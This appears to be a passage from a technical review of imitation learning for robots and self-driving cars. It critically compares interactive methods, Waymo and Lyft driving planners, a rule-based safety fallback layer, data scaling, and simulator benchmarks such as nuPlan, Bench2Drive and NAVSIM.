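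Cai and colleagues do count the time an expert spends watching. They gave every method 2,000 steps of expert involvement, and every HG-DAgger step counts because the expert has to watch throughout. HG-DAgger therefore learned from about 900 expert actions in 2,000 steps of driving, while AIM had 1,900 expert actions in 7,700 steps. AIM succeeded in 82% of test runs and HG-DAgger in 61%. The comparison is fair if an hour of watching costs as much as an hour of driving, but quite unfair if labels are the scarce resource.

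The expert in that study was a neural network. Cai and colleagues explain that trials with people are slow and that the results vary a great deal between trials. That is true, but anyone deploying the method would have to deal with that variation. A network doesn't get bored or look away, and it reacts at once. In the first stage of training, this one took over whenever its action differed from the novice's by more than a threshold, which is the same rule AIM learns to predict. MILE had a similar advantage in simulation, where it should do well because the simulated humans intervened according to its own model of people.

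The evidence for MILE from real people is more limited than the table may suggest. On the real arm, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three runs each, while its rivals hardly improved. The ten participants took part in a different study, where MILE predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or a rule that always predicted no takeover. That result supports MILE's model of intervention, but it doesn't show that ten different people could each train a better policy with MILE than with HG-DAgger.

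The studies also include few repeated training runs. Korkmaz and Bıyık report three random seeds per method in simulation, and Cai and colleagues report five. Cai and colleagues average the best checkpoint from each run, which inflates every method's score and may inflate the scores of erratic methods most.

Few of these numbers measure harm. With a human available to help, ThriftyDAgger completed the ring task in all 20 trials. The zero-event bound on its failure rate is therefore about 14%, but a failure here means only that the ring was not threaded. Of the trials in the table, only the small one by Kelly and colleagues counted collisions on a real vehicle.

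### Comparisons from 2026

*BlenDAgger* (2026) compares its method directly with HG-DAgger on real robots. During an intervention, the method blends the human's commands with the policy's instead of switching between them. Its final success rate was 50% against HG-DAgger's 15% at scooping almonds, and 70% against 40% at stowing items in a cupboard. In simulation, it reached 27% against 19% at preparing coffee and 12% against 5% at a microwave task, while both methods levelled off at about 90% on simple picking and placing.

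This comparison accounts for effort better than most. BlenDAgger took 5.9% less time to collect its data, and the number of intervention steps did not differ reliably. The study concludes that blending caused the gap, rather than when or how people chose to intervene. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the Bayes factor for a difference in intervention steps was 0.57. The data were therefore a little over half as likely if the methods differed as if they didn't, which is only weak evidence against a difference.

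*Reward-DAgger* (2026) compares three robot-gated methods on a real robot with human interventions: Reward-DAgger, ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger. Reward-DAgger uses a general model of task progress to decide when to ask for help, while Diff-DAgger asks when a diffusion model's training loss is high. Reward-DAgger scored highest in most settings on a measure that includes whether the robot's state was still recoverable when it called for help. The other two often asked for help during runs that were going well, especially early in training. The researchers left three other methods out of the real-world test because they needed recalibrating on fresh runs of each new policy, and calibration on only 20 runs was highly unstable.

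In both studies, the team that invented one of the methods also ran the comparison. A single targeted search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from January 2025 onwards found no comparison by a team that was not testing its own method. The search did not cover the wider web or news.

### Whether the expert needs to be there at all

Interactive methods make sense only if correcting the novice during its runs teaches it more than the same effort spent on ordinary demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra dispute that advantage in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They study cloning with the log loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. They assume that the policies available to the learner include the expert's, and that the same policy applies at every time step.

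Let T be the number of decisions in a run, R the largest possible total loss in a run, n the number of recorded runs and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra loss from cloning was about R × T × ln|Π| / n under the older analysis. Under the new one, it is about R × ln|Π| / n. The factor T disappears because the new analysis treats each run as a whole. The chance that the cloned policy departs from the expert anywhere in a new run is about ln|Π| / n, however long the run is, and the total loss in a run with a departure is at most R.

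With 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 decisions each, R equal to 1,000 and ln|Π| equal to 10, the older bound is 10,000, which is useless because the worst possible result is 1,000. The new bound is 10. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better without further assumptions. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make cloning worse.

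Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reply that such results don't carry over to physical control. Foster and colleagues' results require the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible when the choice is between a few buttons. But a policy that steers 2.30 degrees when the expert steered 2.31 has failed to match, and this will happen at almost every step. The outcome then depends on whether these small errors die out or grow.

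Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.05, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Each expert's way of steering would destabilise the other system, so a learner that imitates closely must be wrong about one of them. When they simulated a system of this kind, doing nothing eventually beat every learned policy.

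Their result holds for any method that learns only from recordings, provided the learned policy responds smoothly to the current state and has no randomness beyond noise that is the same everywhere. Policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunking) can avoid it. So can diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise, and even plain cloning if the demonstrations are varied enough. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two of these remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Chunking works if the system is stable without feedback. Adding noise while the expert demonstrates shows the policy how to correct small deviations, much as Pomerleau's shifted images did.

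A car doesn't meet the condition for chunking, because it will leave its lane if it has a small heading error and the wheel is held still. For systems that are actually unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in error.

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how closely a policy can match the expert and what form it may take. Later work has tested Foster and colleagues' other assumptions. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reports that error amplification returns when the available policies don't include the expert's, a finding it credits to a 2025 paper by Foster and others. The expert's policy is likely to be missing in driving, where a person may react to a siren that the cameras can't pick up. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for interaction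 when the expert's feedback is noisy, as human feedback is.

The comparison also depends on how the expert's effort is measured. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, so a run in which the expert labels every step counts the same as a demonstration. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each labelled state instead, and proves that by this measure an interactive method beats cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

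Theory therefore gives some reason to expect that takeovers help in training a car. It also suggests easy ways to improve cloning, so an interactive method that has beaten only plain cloning may not beat the improved version.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would start every method from the same policy, trained on the same demonstrations. Korkmaz and Bıyık normally gave no demonstrations to the methods they compared with MILE, although those methods usually assume some. When they supplied a few in one task, the imitation-learning methods among them became competitive with MILE before their performance levelled off.

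Each method should then get the same number of human minutes, including time spent watching, waiting and taking over. The organisers should log these separately, so that a reader who thinks watching should count for less can recalculate the total. The teachers should be people, working in sessions long enough to get bored, and each person should use every method in random order. One group of policies should get no takeovers. Its teachers would spend their minutes on extra demonstrations with added noise, and its policies would use chunking where the system allows it.

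A comparison of these methods should also limit tuning. Korkmaz and Bıyık set MILE's effort constant c from 3 to 150, depending on the task. Every method should get the same amount of tuning, preferably from a team that invented none of them.

The organisers should freeze the last policy from each training run, rather than the best one, and test every policy in the same situations, none of which has been used for training or tuning. They should run each policy first without help and then with its alarm on and a person on call. If twelve people each spent two hours on each of five methods, the teaching would take only 120 hours.

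The organisers should count harm separately from success, during training as well as in the test, because a robot can fail harmlessly by freezing in front of a shelf, or succeed in stowing the last plate after cracking two others. They should also record how severe each event was and whether a person prevented something worse. For a car, the obstacles could be simulated, as they were in the HG-DAgger trial.

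## Driving planners trained on recorded human driving at Waymo and Lyft

To collect data on takeovers, somebody has to sit in the car and wait for them. Recordings of ordinary driving are easier to collect, and a company with a test fleet gathers more of them every day. The NVIDIA car of 2016 learned from about 72 hours of driving, which is very little by industrial standards. Engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, and at Level 5, a self-driving division that Lyft sold to Toyota in 2021, had more data but found that plain imitation still fell short, so each team added something to make up for it.

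The Waymo and Lyft networks learned only to choose the car's path. Separate perception software first turned the camera and laser data into a map with a labelled box for each road user. Learning to plan from this map is easier than learning to steer from raw images.

### ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner at Waymo on about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received a top-down picture of an 80-by-80-metre area showing the road, traffic lights, speed limits, route and other road users. It output ten positions for the car over the next two seconds, and a controller converted them into steering and acceleration.

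In simulation, the cloned planner stopped at stop signs and red lights and followed its lane. But on a narrow street, it sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or hit it. In 20 runs that started off-centre approaching a bend, it never got back to its lane.

The team also had to keep the network from relying too heavily on the car's own recent path, which was one of its inputs. When a recorded driver approaches a stop sign, the recent path shows the car already slowing down. A network can therefore learn to stop only when the car is already slowing, and then fail to start slowing when it drives by itself. Bansal and colleagues removed the recent path from half of the training examples so that the network had to use the stop sign instead.

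The Waymo team then created examples of mistakes that the drivers hadn't made. Their software took a recorded path, shifted its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the shifted point, to the original end, so that the second half shows a car returning to its lane. Pomerleau's shifted images served a similar purpose, but unlike them, some of Waymo's altered paths run into other cars or off the road, and the team kept these on purpose.

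A network that simply copied those paths would learn to crash, so the team added penalties to the training objective. Let B(x, y) be the probability the network gives to its own car covering the point (x, y) of the picture. Let O(x, y) be 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. Then

collision loss = average over the picture of B(x, y) × O(x, y).

This is zero if the planned position overlaps nothing. The loss for leaving the road has the same form, with O marking everything that isn't road. These losses soon stop having any effect if the network trains only on expert recordings, because a network that stays close to a collision-free path has no overlap to penalise, so the altered paths are needed to produce overlaps. The team switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, so that the network learned from the penalties without also being trained to match the recorded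 path.

The final planner hit the parked car in 2 of 20 runs (10%), while the other versions hit it about half the time. It recovered from all 20 off-centre starts. It did less well behind a slow car, where it twice grazed the edge of the road while trying to squeeze past. Bansal and colleagues warn that the 10% isn't an absolute measure, because some runs started too fast for any driver to avoid the parked car. Tests on twenty hand-built scenes can show which change to the planner helped, but they can't be used to estimate a collision rate for a city.

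The cloned planner drove much worse than the final one, even though it matched recorded driving more closely on 10,000 test examples. Anyone choosing between them by this open-loop score would have picked the worse planner.

Waymo did little testing of the planner on a real vehicle. *Learning to Drive*, a post Waymo published with the paper, describes a minivan that followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns on a private test track. Neither the post nor the paper gives the distance driven or the number of runs or takeovers. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the planner was "not yet fully competitive with motion planning approaches".

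### Why good driving contains so little danger

Waymo lacked recordings of near-collisions partly because it didn't want its drivers to get into them just to teach a network how to get out. Some hazards, such as a child running out between parked cars, are also rare, and skilled drivers make them rarer by slowing down beforehand. The recording then shows a car slowing gently beside a row of parked cars, but not what to do when the child is two car lengths away and the car is going 30 miles per hour. Covariate shift adds to the problem because the planner's own mistakes create hazards that are missing from the recordings.

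A much larger data set makes little difference here. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel et al., 2025) used 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, cut into 541 million overlapping training examples. A hazard that comes up once in a million miles would appear in that data five or six times. Each recorded stretch yields about nine examples, so at most about 50 of the 541 million would show the hazard. Doubling the data would raise that number to about 100 but leave the proportion at about one in ten million. Training minimises average error, so a planner could get all of those examples badly wrong and its average error would barely rise.

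More data of the same kind therefore helps most with what the planner already does fairly well. But in a 2024 study by Zheng and others, described in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly sampled ones.

### SafetyNet's fallback layer

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) expected a learned planner to make mistakes, so in *SafetyNet* they backed it up with hand-written rules. Their planner, built at Level 5, learned by imitation from 300 hours of driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, and its training also used altered paths like Waymo's. Each plan then went through these steps.

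1. The software checks that the car can physically follow the plan, with limits on acceleration, curvature and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).
2. It checks for a breach of traffic rules: running a stop sign or red light, failing to give way, or leaving the drivable surface.
3. It compares the plan with the predicted positions of other road users, and looks for overlaps, short gaps and a short time to collision.
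4. If the plan passes every check, the car follows it.
5. If it fails any of them, the software generates alternatives that stay in lane and keep a set speed, keep a set distance or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on each.
6. The car follows whichever acceptable alternative is closest to the original plan.

Vitelli and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with and without this layer.

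| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | Planner with fallback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passiveness (well behind the human driver and much slower) | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

A collision here includes coming within 5 centimetres of an object or road boundary. The original planner collided every 11 miles, and even after the 95% cut, the final system still collided about every 217 miles. That final rate, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, is also uncertain because it may rest on about five collisions. The test set held 80 hours of driving, which is about 1,000 miles at the average speed in Waymo's 2025 data. With five collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6 to 12 per 1,000 miles.

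The team then drove the system for more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. It merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked cars. The fallback layer controlled the car 7.9% of the time. Vitelli and colleagues don't report how often the safety drivers took over. Even if there were no collisions and no takeovers, the zero-event bound for 150 miles is 20 collisions per 1,000 miles. A car that collided at the simulated rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles would complete 150 miles without a collision half the time.

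### Does a fallback layer make a learned planner safe?

Vitelli and colleagues argue that their fallback layer lets a team safely deploy even an immature planner. They have some evidence for this from planners they trained on 5, 50, 150 and 300 hours of data. With the fallback layer, the simulated collision rate stayed close to zero for all of them. The layer evidently prevents most of the collisions it was built to prevent, even when the planner is poor.

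The rules do need correct perception, and they share their perception with the planner. To use invented figures, suppose the planner proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 miles and the rules miss one such plan in 20, so a dangerous plan gets through once in 20,000 miles. Suppose also that perception misses something in the car's path once in 5,000 miles. Neither the planner nor the rules can respond to an object missing from their input, so the combined failure rate is 1/20,000 + 1/5,000, or once in 4,000 miles. Making the planner ten times better would improve this only to about once in 4,900 miles.

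SafetyNet's simulation was a poor test for this kind of failure because its scenes consisted of recorded perception output. A pedestrian whom perception had missed was absent from the scene, so the simulation couldn't register a collision with them.

The fallback's rules must also cover the hazard. Vitelli and colleagues describe a simulated failure in which the car was close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback could not keep a comfortable gap because its rules set no minimum distance from the line and did not fully allow for errors in predicting what others would do. Engineers can now write a rule for that case, but only because it came up in simulation.

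A fallback layer can also create new risks. A car that hesitates or brakes when others expect it to go may get hit from behind. The simulated traffic could brake to avoid collisions, so the test would tend to undercount such crashes, which matters because the system had become 29.5% more passive. The fallback may also leave the car at a position and speed that the planner would never have chosen and no driver demonstrated, so the planner would face covariate shift again when it takes back control.

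A fallback layer is well worth having, but the whole system still needs to be validated, using its own perception, among road users who can make mistakes. A separate test of the planner and a sensible list of rules are not enough. The "safety guarantees" that Vitelli and colleagues mention guarantee only that a plan has passed certain checks, given what the car perceived and predicted.

### Imitation with a reward

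Rules that act after planning leave the planner as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the planner itself: it lets a policy practise, usually in simulation, and adjusts it to earn a higher score, called the reward. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), another Waymo study, combined this with imitation in a method called BC-SAC. Leaving out a term that encourages variety, the policy is trained to maximise

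expected future reward + λ × log-probability of the expert's actions,

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The reward penalises the car for coming too close to another road user or to the edge of the road, with a default margin of one metre. It contains nothing about smoothness or manners, which the policy picks up from the recordings. In familiar situations imitation does most of the work, and in unfamiliar ones the policy has to rely on the reward.

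The researchers had over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the dangerous ones, they trained a classifier to predict whether one of the company's existing planners would crash or nearly crash in each segment. They compared BC-SAC with plain cloning, with reinforcement learning alone (SAC), and with MGAIL, an imitation method that practises in simulation until its driving resembles the expert's. All four did best when trained on the hardest 10% of segments. The table gives the percentage of test segments in which each method, trained on that 10%, had at least one collision or road departure.

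| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Unfiltered test set | Distance covered, relative to the human (unfiltered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

The study's headline improvements of 38% and 40% both come from the first column, where BC-SAC's 2.59 is 38% lower than MGAIL's 4.21 and 40% lower than SAC's 4.33. It is also 55% lower than the figure for plain cloning. These percentages describe failures in simulated ten-second segments from the hardest 1%, not crashes per mile. The test set had about 1,200 of these segments, so the 38% improvement is a drop from roughly 51 failed segments to 31.

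On the unfiltered test set, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, though the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also drove less distance on that set than either imitation method. Some of its advantage on hard segments may come from driving more slowly, which gives it fewer chances to collide.

A failure in 2.81% of ten-second segments is a high rate, about one for every six minutes of driving. Some of these failures are weak evidence about the policy, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react. In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures that the researchers examined, a replayed road user hit a car that had moved away from its recorded position. In another seven, the policy collided after encroaching on another lane, which happened in none of the 40 MGAIL failures. The reward covered collisions and road edges but not traffic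 rules.

Even so, this is good evidence that a simple reward helps in situations where demonstrations are scarce. Cloning can't get the same benefit by focusing on dangerous situations. Training it on only the hardest 1% of segments raised its failure rate on such segments from 5.79% to 7.66%, so it evidently needs plenty of ordinary driving data as well.

### Closed-loop gains from more data

Two developers have since measured how performance changes over a wide range of data set sizes, and their closed-loop results disagree.

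Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained camera-based networks at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Open-loop error kept falling up to the largest data set, but with diminishing returns. They estimate that cutting the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and cutting it by 5% would take 273,000. They also ran the networks in a realistic simulator, on two motorway scenarios with little traffic, and measured how far the car got before it left the drivable area. This distance grew until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about a kilometre, with no measurable improvement from the further 32-fold increase in data.

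At Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in closed-loop simulation fell steadily as they increased training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. But they enlarged the models and the data together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of data. They also count a run as a failure if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. Better timing alone could therefore reduce the total, and they don't report collisions separately.

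The set-ups differ enough to explain the disagreement. NVIDIA's networks had to interpret the simulator's artificial images and saw no past frames. Waymo's models received the output of a perception system and five seconds of history, and their simulated traffic included road users that could react. Naumann and colleagues tried altering the training images to suit the simulator, but this didn't work, and they attributed part of the plateau to covariate shift. Scale therefore improved closed-loop driving in at least one simulator, but neither study measured this effect on a road.

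### How the methods fit together now

In much of the work from 2026, imitation is only the first stage of training. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a later stage that aims at good closed-loop behaviour instead of a close match to recordings. This stage often uses reinforcement learning. *SimWAM* (2026) applies a reward directly to the part of the model that generates the car's path. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the plan from an imitation-trained model and uses reinforcement learning to find corrections to it.

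The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of practice steps, and for a policy that sees through cameras, a simulator has to render new images at every step. *OPTED* (2026) tries to avoid most of this computation by using a teacher that needs no rendered images, and it draws on DAgger. *DriveZero* (2026) moves further from human demonstrations, using recorded human driving to supply starting scenes rather than behavior to copy. A policy first learns to drive by reinforcement learning without camera images, and a camera-only policy then learns from that policy's driving. This approach depends more on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Waymo pointed out in 2018 that reinforcement learning needs an accurate model of how other road users behave.

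These training methods don't specify which hand-written rules run beside the learned model in a car on the road. *Imitation Is Not Enough* describes BC-SAC as compatible with a fallback layer but leaves combining the two to future work. In 2018, the planner in Waymo's cars mixed machine learning with explicit reasoning. A fleet's crash record, including Waymo's, reflects whatever combination of learned and hand-written parts the cars were running, so it can't by itself show how much of the safety came from imitation.

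## Simulator and benchmark comparisons of driving policies

A public benchmark tests every policy on the same roads and traffic, with the same scoring rules, which a company's fleet record can't do. It could provide the fair comparison of training methods that the small trials lack if the policies differed only in how they were trained, but most benchmarks rank finished systems, which also differ in their sensors, data and hand-written rules.

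### NoCrash and the limits of cloning

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) introduced NoCrash, a benchmark that runs in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. The car has to reach a destination in a small town with no, regular or dense traffic. A trip fails if the car runs out of time or has more than a slight collision. Running a red light doesn't count as a failure unless a collision follows.

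The team evaluated policies over more than 80 hours of simulated driving. They measured the share of trips completed by their best cloned network, which was trained on 10 hours of demonstrations.

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

The network handled unfamiliar streets well but other road users badly. The rival methods did worse, and none completed more than 14% of trips in dense traffic in the new town.

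More training data often didn't help. Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and most of the best results came from 10 hours. The extra hours added little new information and strengthened a misleading pattern. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always stationary in the next frame too, so a network can learn not to accelerate when its speed is low. This "inertia problem" accounted for a larger share of failed trips as the training data grew. Waymo's planner had a similar weakness when it relied on its own recent path.

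The results also depended heavily on luck. The team trained the same network 12 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and found that success in dense traffic could change by up to 42%. In one pair, one network tended to hit the car in front, while the other stopped so often that it ran out of time. A benchmark that tests only one network per method may therefore rank a method highly because of a lucky training run.

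The expert in NoCrash was a program with full knowledge of the simulated town, and it never crashed. Behavior cloning struggled even with these clean demonstrations, and human demonstrations are messier.

### nuPlan and the rule-based winner

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and the planner receives a detailed map and the true position of every road user. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human's over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, road departures and comfort. nuPlan calculates it once with other road users repeating their recorded movements and once with the other cars reacting.

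The reacting cars use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap it wants to keep. The constant a limits acceleration, and δ controls how sharply acceleration falls off near the target speed. On an empty road, the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term equals 1 and the car starts to brake.

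Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested this formula as a planner and then improved it. The improved planner, PDM-Closed, generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep a constant velocity, and picks the one with the best score. If the chosen path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

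| Planner | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 59 | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned; ignores other road users) | 50 | 54 | 86 |
| IDM (rules) | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus a learned correction) | 93 | 92 | 84 |
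| Recorded human path | 94 | 80 | 100 |

Both rule-based planners beat every learned planner in closed-loop tests, although their paths matched human paths least closely. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, even though it ignored other road users.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores measure different abilities. To match a human path for eight seconds, a planner mostly has to predict the driver's lane and speed. IDM may choose another lane and drive in it safely, which gives it a very poor open-loop score. PDM-Open follows the human's lane closely in a single prediction, but in closed loop its small errors accumulate until it leaves the road.

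The clearest example is PDM-Hybrid, whose learned part corrects the planned path only after the first two seconds, a part of the path the simulated car's controller never uses. So the car drives exactly as it does under PDM-Closed, yet the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. Applying the correction to the whole path lowered the closed-loop score with reacting traffic from 92 to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

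This result doesn't show that rules drive better than learned policies on a road. PDM-Closed chose its paths with a scoring function much like the benchmark's, relied on perfect perception and couldn't change lanes. It also outscored the recorded human path by 12 points when traffic reacted, but that is weak evidence that it drove better than a person. The human's path suited the real traffic, and the simulated cars behaved differently.

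Learned planners have since caught up on nuPlan. *DriveZero* reports a mean closed-loop score of 93.57 over three test sets for its teacher policy, which scored higher than the recorded human path on all three. That policy learned by reinforcement learning, so the result is little evidence for imitation.

### How current benchmarks score a drive

Bench2Drive, a widely used CARLA benchmark, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each designed around one difficult situation. Its main measure is

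driving score = average over routes of (percentage completed × penalty factors).

The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that reaches the end of its route but runs a red light and hits another vehicle scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42. If its only mistake is to hit a pedestrian, it scores 50, the same as a car that stops harmlessly halfway.

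A policy can get a high average score and still do a great deal of harm. One that finished all 220 routes but hit a pedestrian on 22 of them would score 95, about the best published score for a policy that drives from sensors. Bench2Drive therefore also reports a success rate, the share of routes completed without an infraction. But even a perfect run covers only about 33 kilometres, so the zero-event bound is one infraction every 11 kilometres.

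NAVSIM uses real recordings. It asks the policy once for a four-second path and, in its first version, calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12.

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area, and failing either can reduce the score to zero. The other terms are time to collision, comfort and progress. The second version of NAVSIM adds computer-rendered views from positions near the end of the planned path, to test whether the policy can recover from small deviations. The policy never drives continuously from one plan to the next, so NAVSIM is at best a partial closed-loop test.

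Waymo's end-to-end driving dataset focuses on rare, safety-critical scenes that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. The policy proposes a five-second path, which earns full marks if it stays within a set margin of a path that human raters approved. Outside that margin, the score falls exponentially. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, report 8.10 for the human driver and 7.31 for a simple network whose only input is its own car's motion. A planner with no view of the road therefore scores within 0.8 points of a person, even in these dangerous scenes.

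### LEAD and the expert that sees too much

In CARLA, the expert is usually a program that reads the positions and speeds of all road users directly from the simulator. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the learner's cameras show only the van and a clear lane, so the learner is trained to brake for no visible reason. The program can also drive through a narrow gap because it has the exact speed of every road user, which the learner has to estimate.

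Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert so that it ignored hidden road users, drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and left more room when turning across oncoming traffic. They then changed how the learner received its route. The original learner was given a single point ahead and had learned to steer straight for it, sometimes into obstacles. The table shows driving scores as the changes accumulated. Longest6 v2 is another CARLA benchmark, with 36 routes of about two kilometres.

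| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert and learner | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the learner can sense | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Route point combined with the sensor data earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three route points in place of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More varied data, larger network, more sensors | 62 | 95.2 |

The effect of the first change is the easiest to isolate, because the network and the amount of data stayed the same. The new expert scored no better than the old one, but it was easier to learn from. Nguyen and colleagues say it's an open question whether similar changes would help with human demonstrations.

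The final policy, TransFuser v6 (TFv6), did far worse in a town it hadn't trained on. Routes there averaged 12.4 kilometres, with about 100 difficult situations each. TFv6 got a distance-adjusted score of 4.0, compared with 2.1 for its predecessor and 58.5 for a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulator. Adding that town to the training data raised TFv6's score to only 14.7. Bench2Drive can't reveal this weakness, because its routes are short and its official training data includes all its towns. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes that data as 10,000 short clips from 12 towns.

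### Whether the rankings agree

TFv6's Bench2Drive result has held up well. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, ran the released network themselves and got a driving score of 94.47, with 86% of routes free of infractions. But its performance is uneven across the five driving abilities that Bench2Drive uses to group its routes. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports TFv6 scores from 40 to 98 on them.

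Claims to lead the benchmark need checking. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims the best closed-loop performance on the same 220 routes, but its score of 77.90 is about 17 points below TFv6's.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found a fault in the test. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the policy's plan. When they stopped this on a ten-route subset, the score of UniAD, a widely cited network, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of VAD, another well-known network, barely changed from 52.37. Under the default controller, a car that drove towards the route points at a constant 5 metres per second without using its cameras scored 48.57. Of the eight models they tested, only UniAD and VAD used this controller, so the fault doesn't explain TFv6's high score.

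Small gaps between scores mean little. Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same model at about 5 points, though Nguyen and colleagues' repeated runs varied much less. Before TFv6, the best published method scored about 2 points higher than the fifth-best.

A different system, DriveZero, leads on NAVSIM. Xiaomi, which developed the system, reports a score of 95.3 on the benchmark's first version, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. The score is for four-second plans.

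*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether policy rankings carry over from one benchmark to another, because it tests the same policies on several. AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey are closed-loop simulators that render camera views from reconstructions of real scenes.

| Policy | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.5 |
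| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| openpilot | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 82.0 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 93.7 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.5 |
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 | not given |

The rank correlation between NAVSIM and AlpaSim is −0.6 across the six policies with both scores. The top two policies on AlpaSim had trained in that simulator. Without them the correlation is still negative, at −0.2, but only four policies remain. The closed-loop simulators agree better with each other, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.71. Wang and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, also in a small sample. With so few policies, the correlation can change greatly depending on which ones are included.

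openpilot is a driver-assistance system in production use on real roads, with a driver responsible for it, yet it comes last on HUGSIM. It can't turn at junctions by itself and often stalls there. It also has the best collision score on HUGSIM, because a stationary car rarely hits anything.

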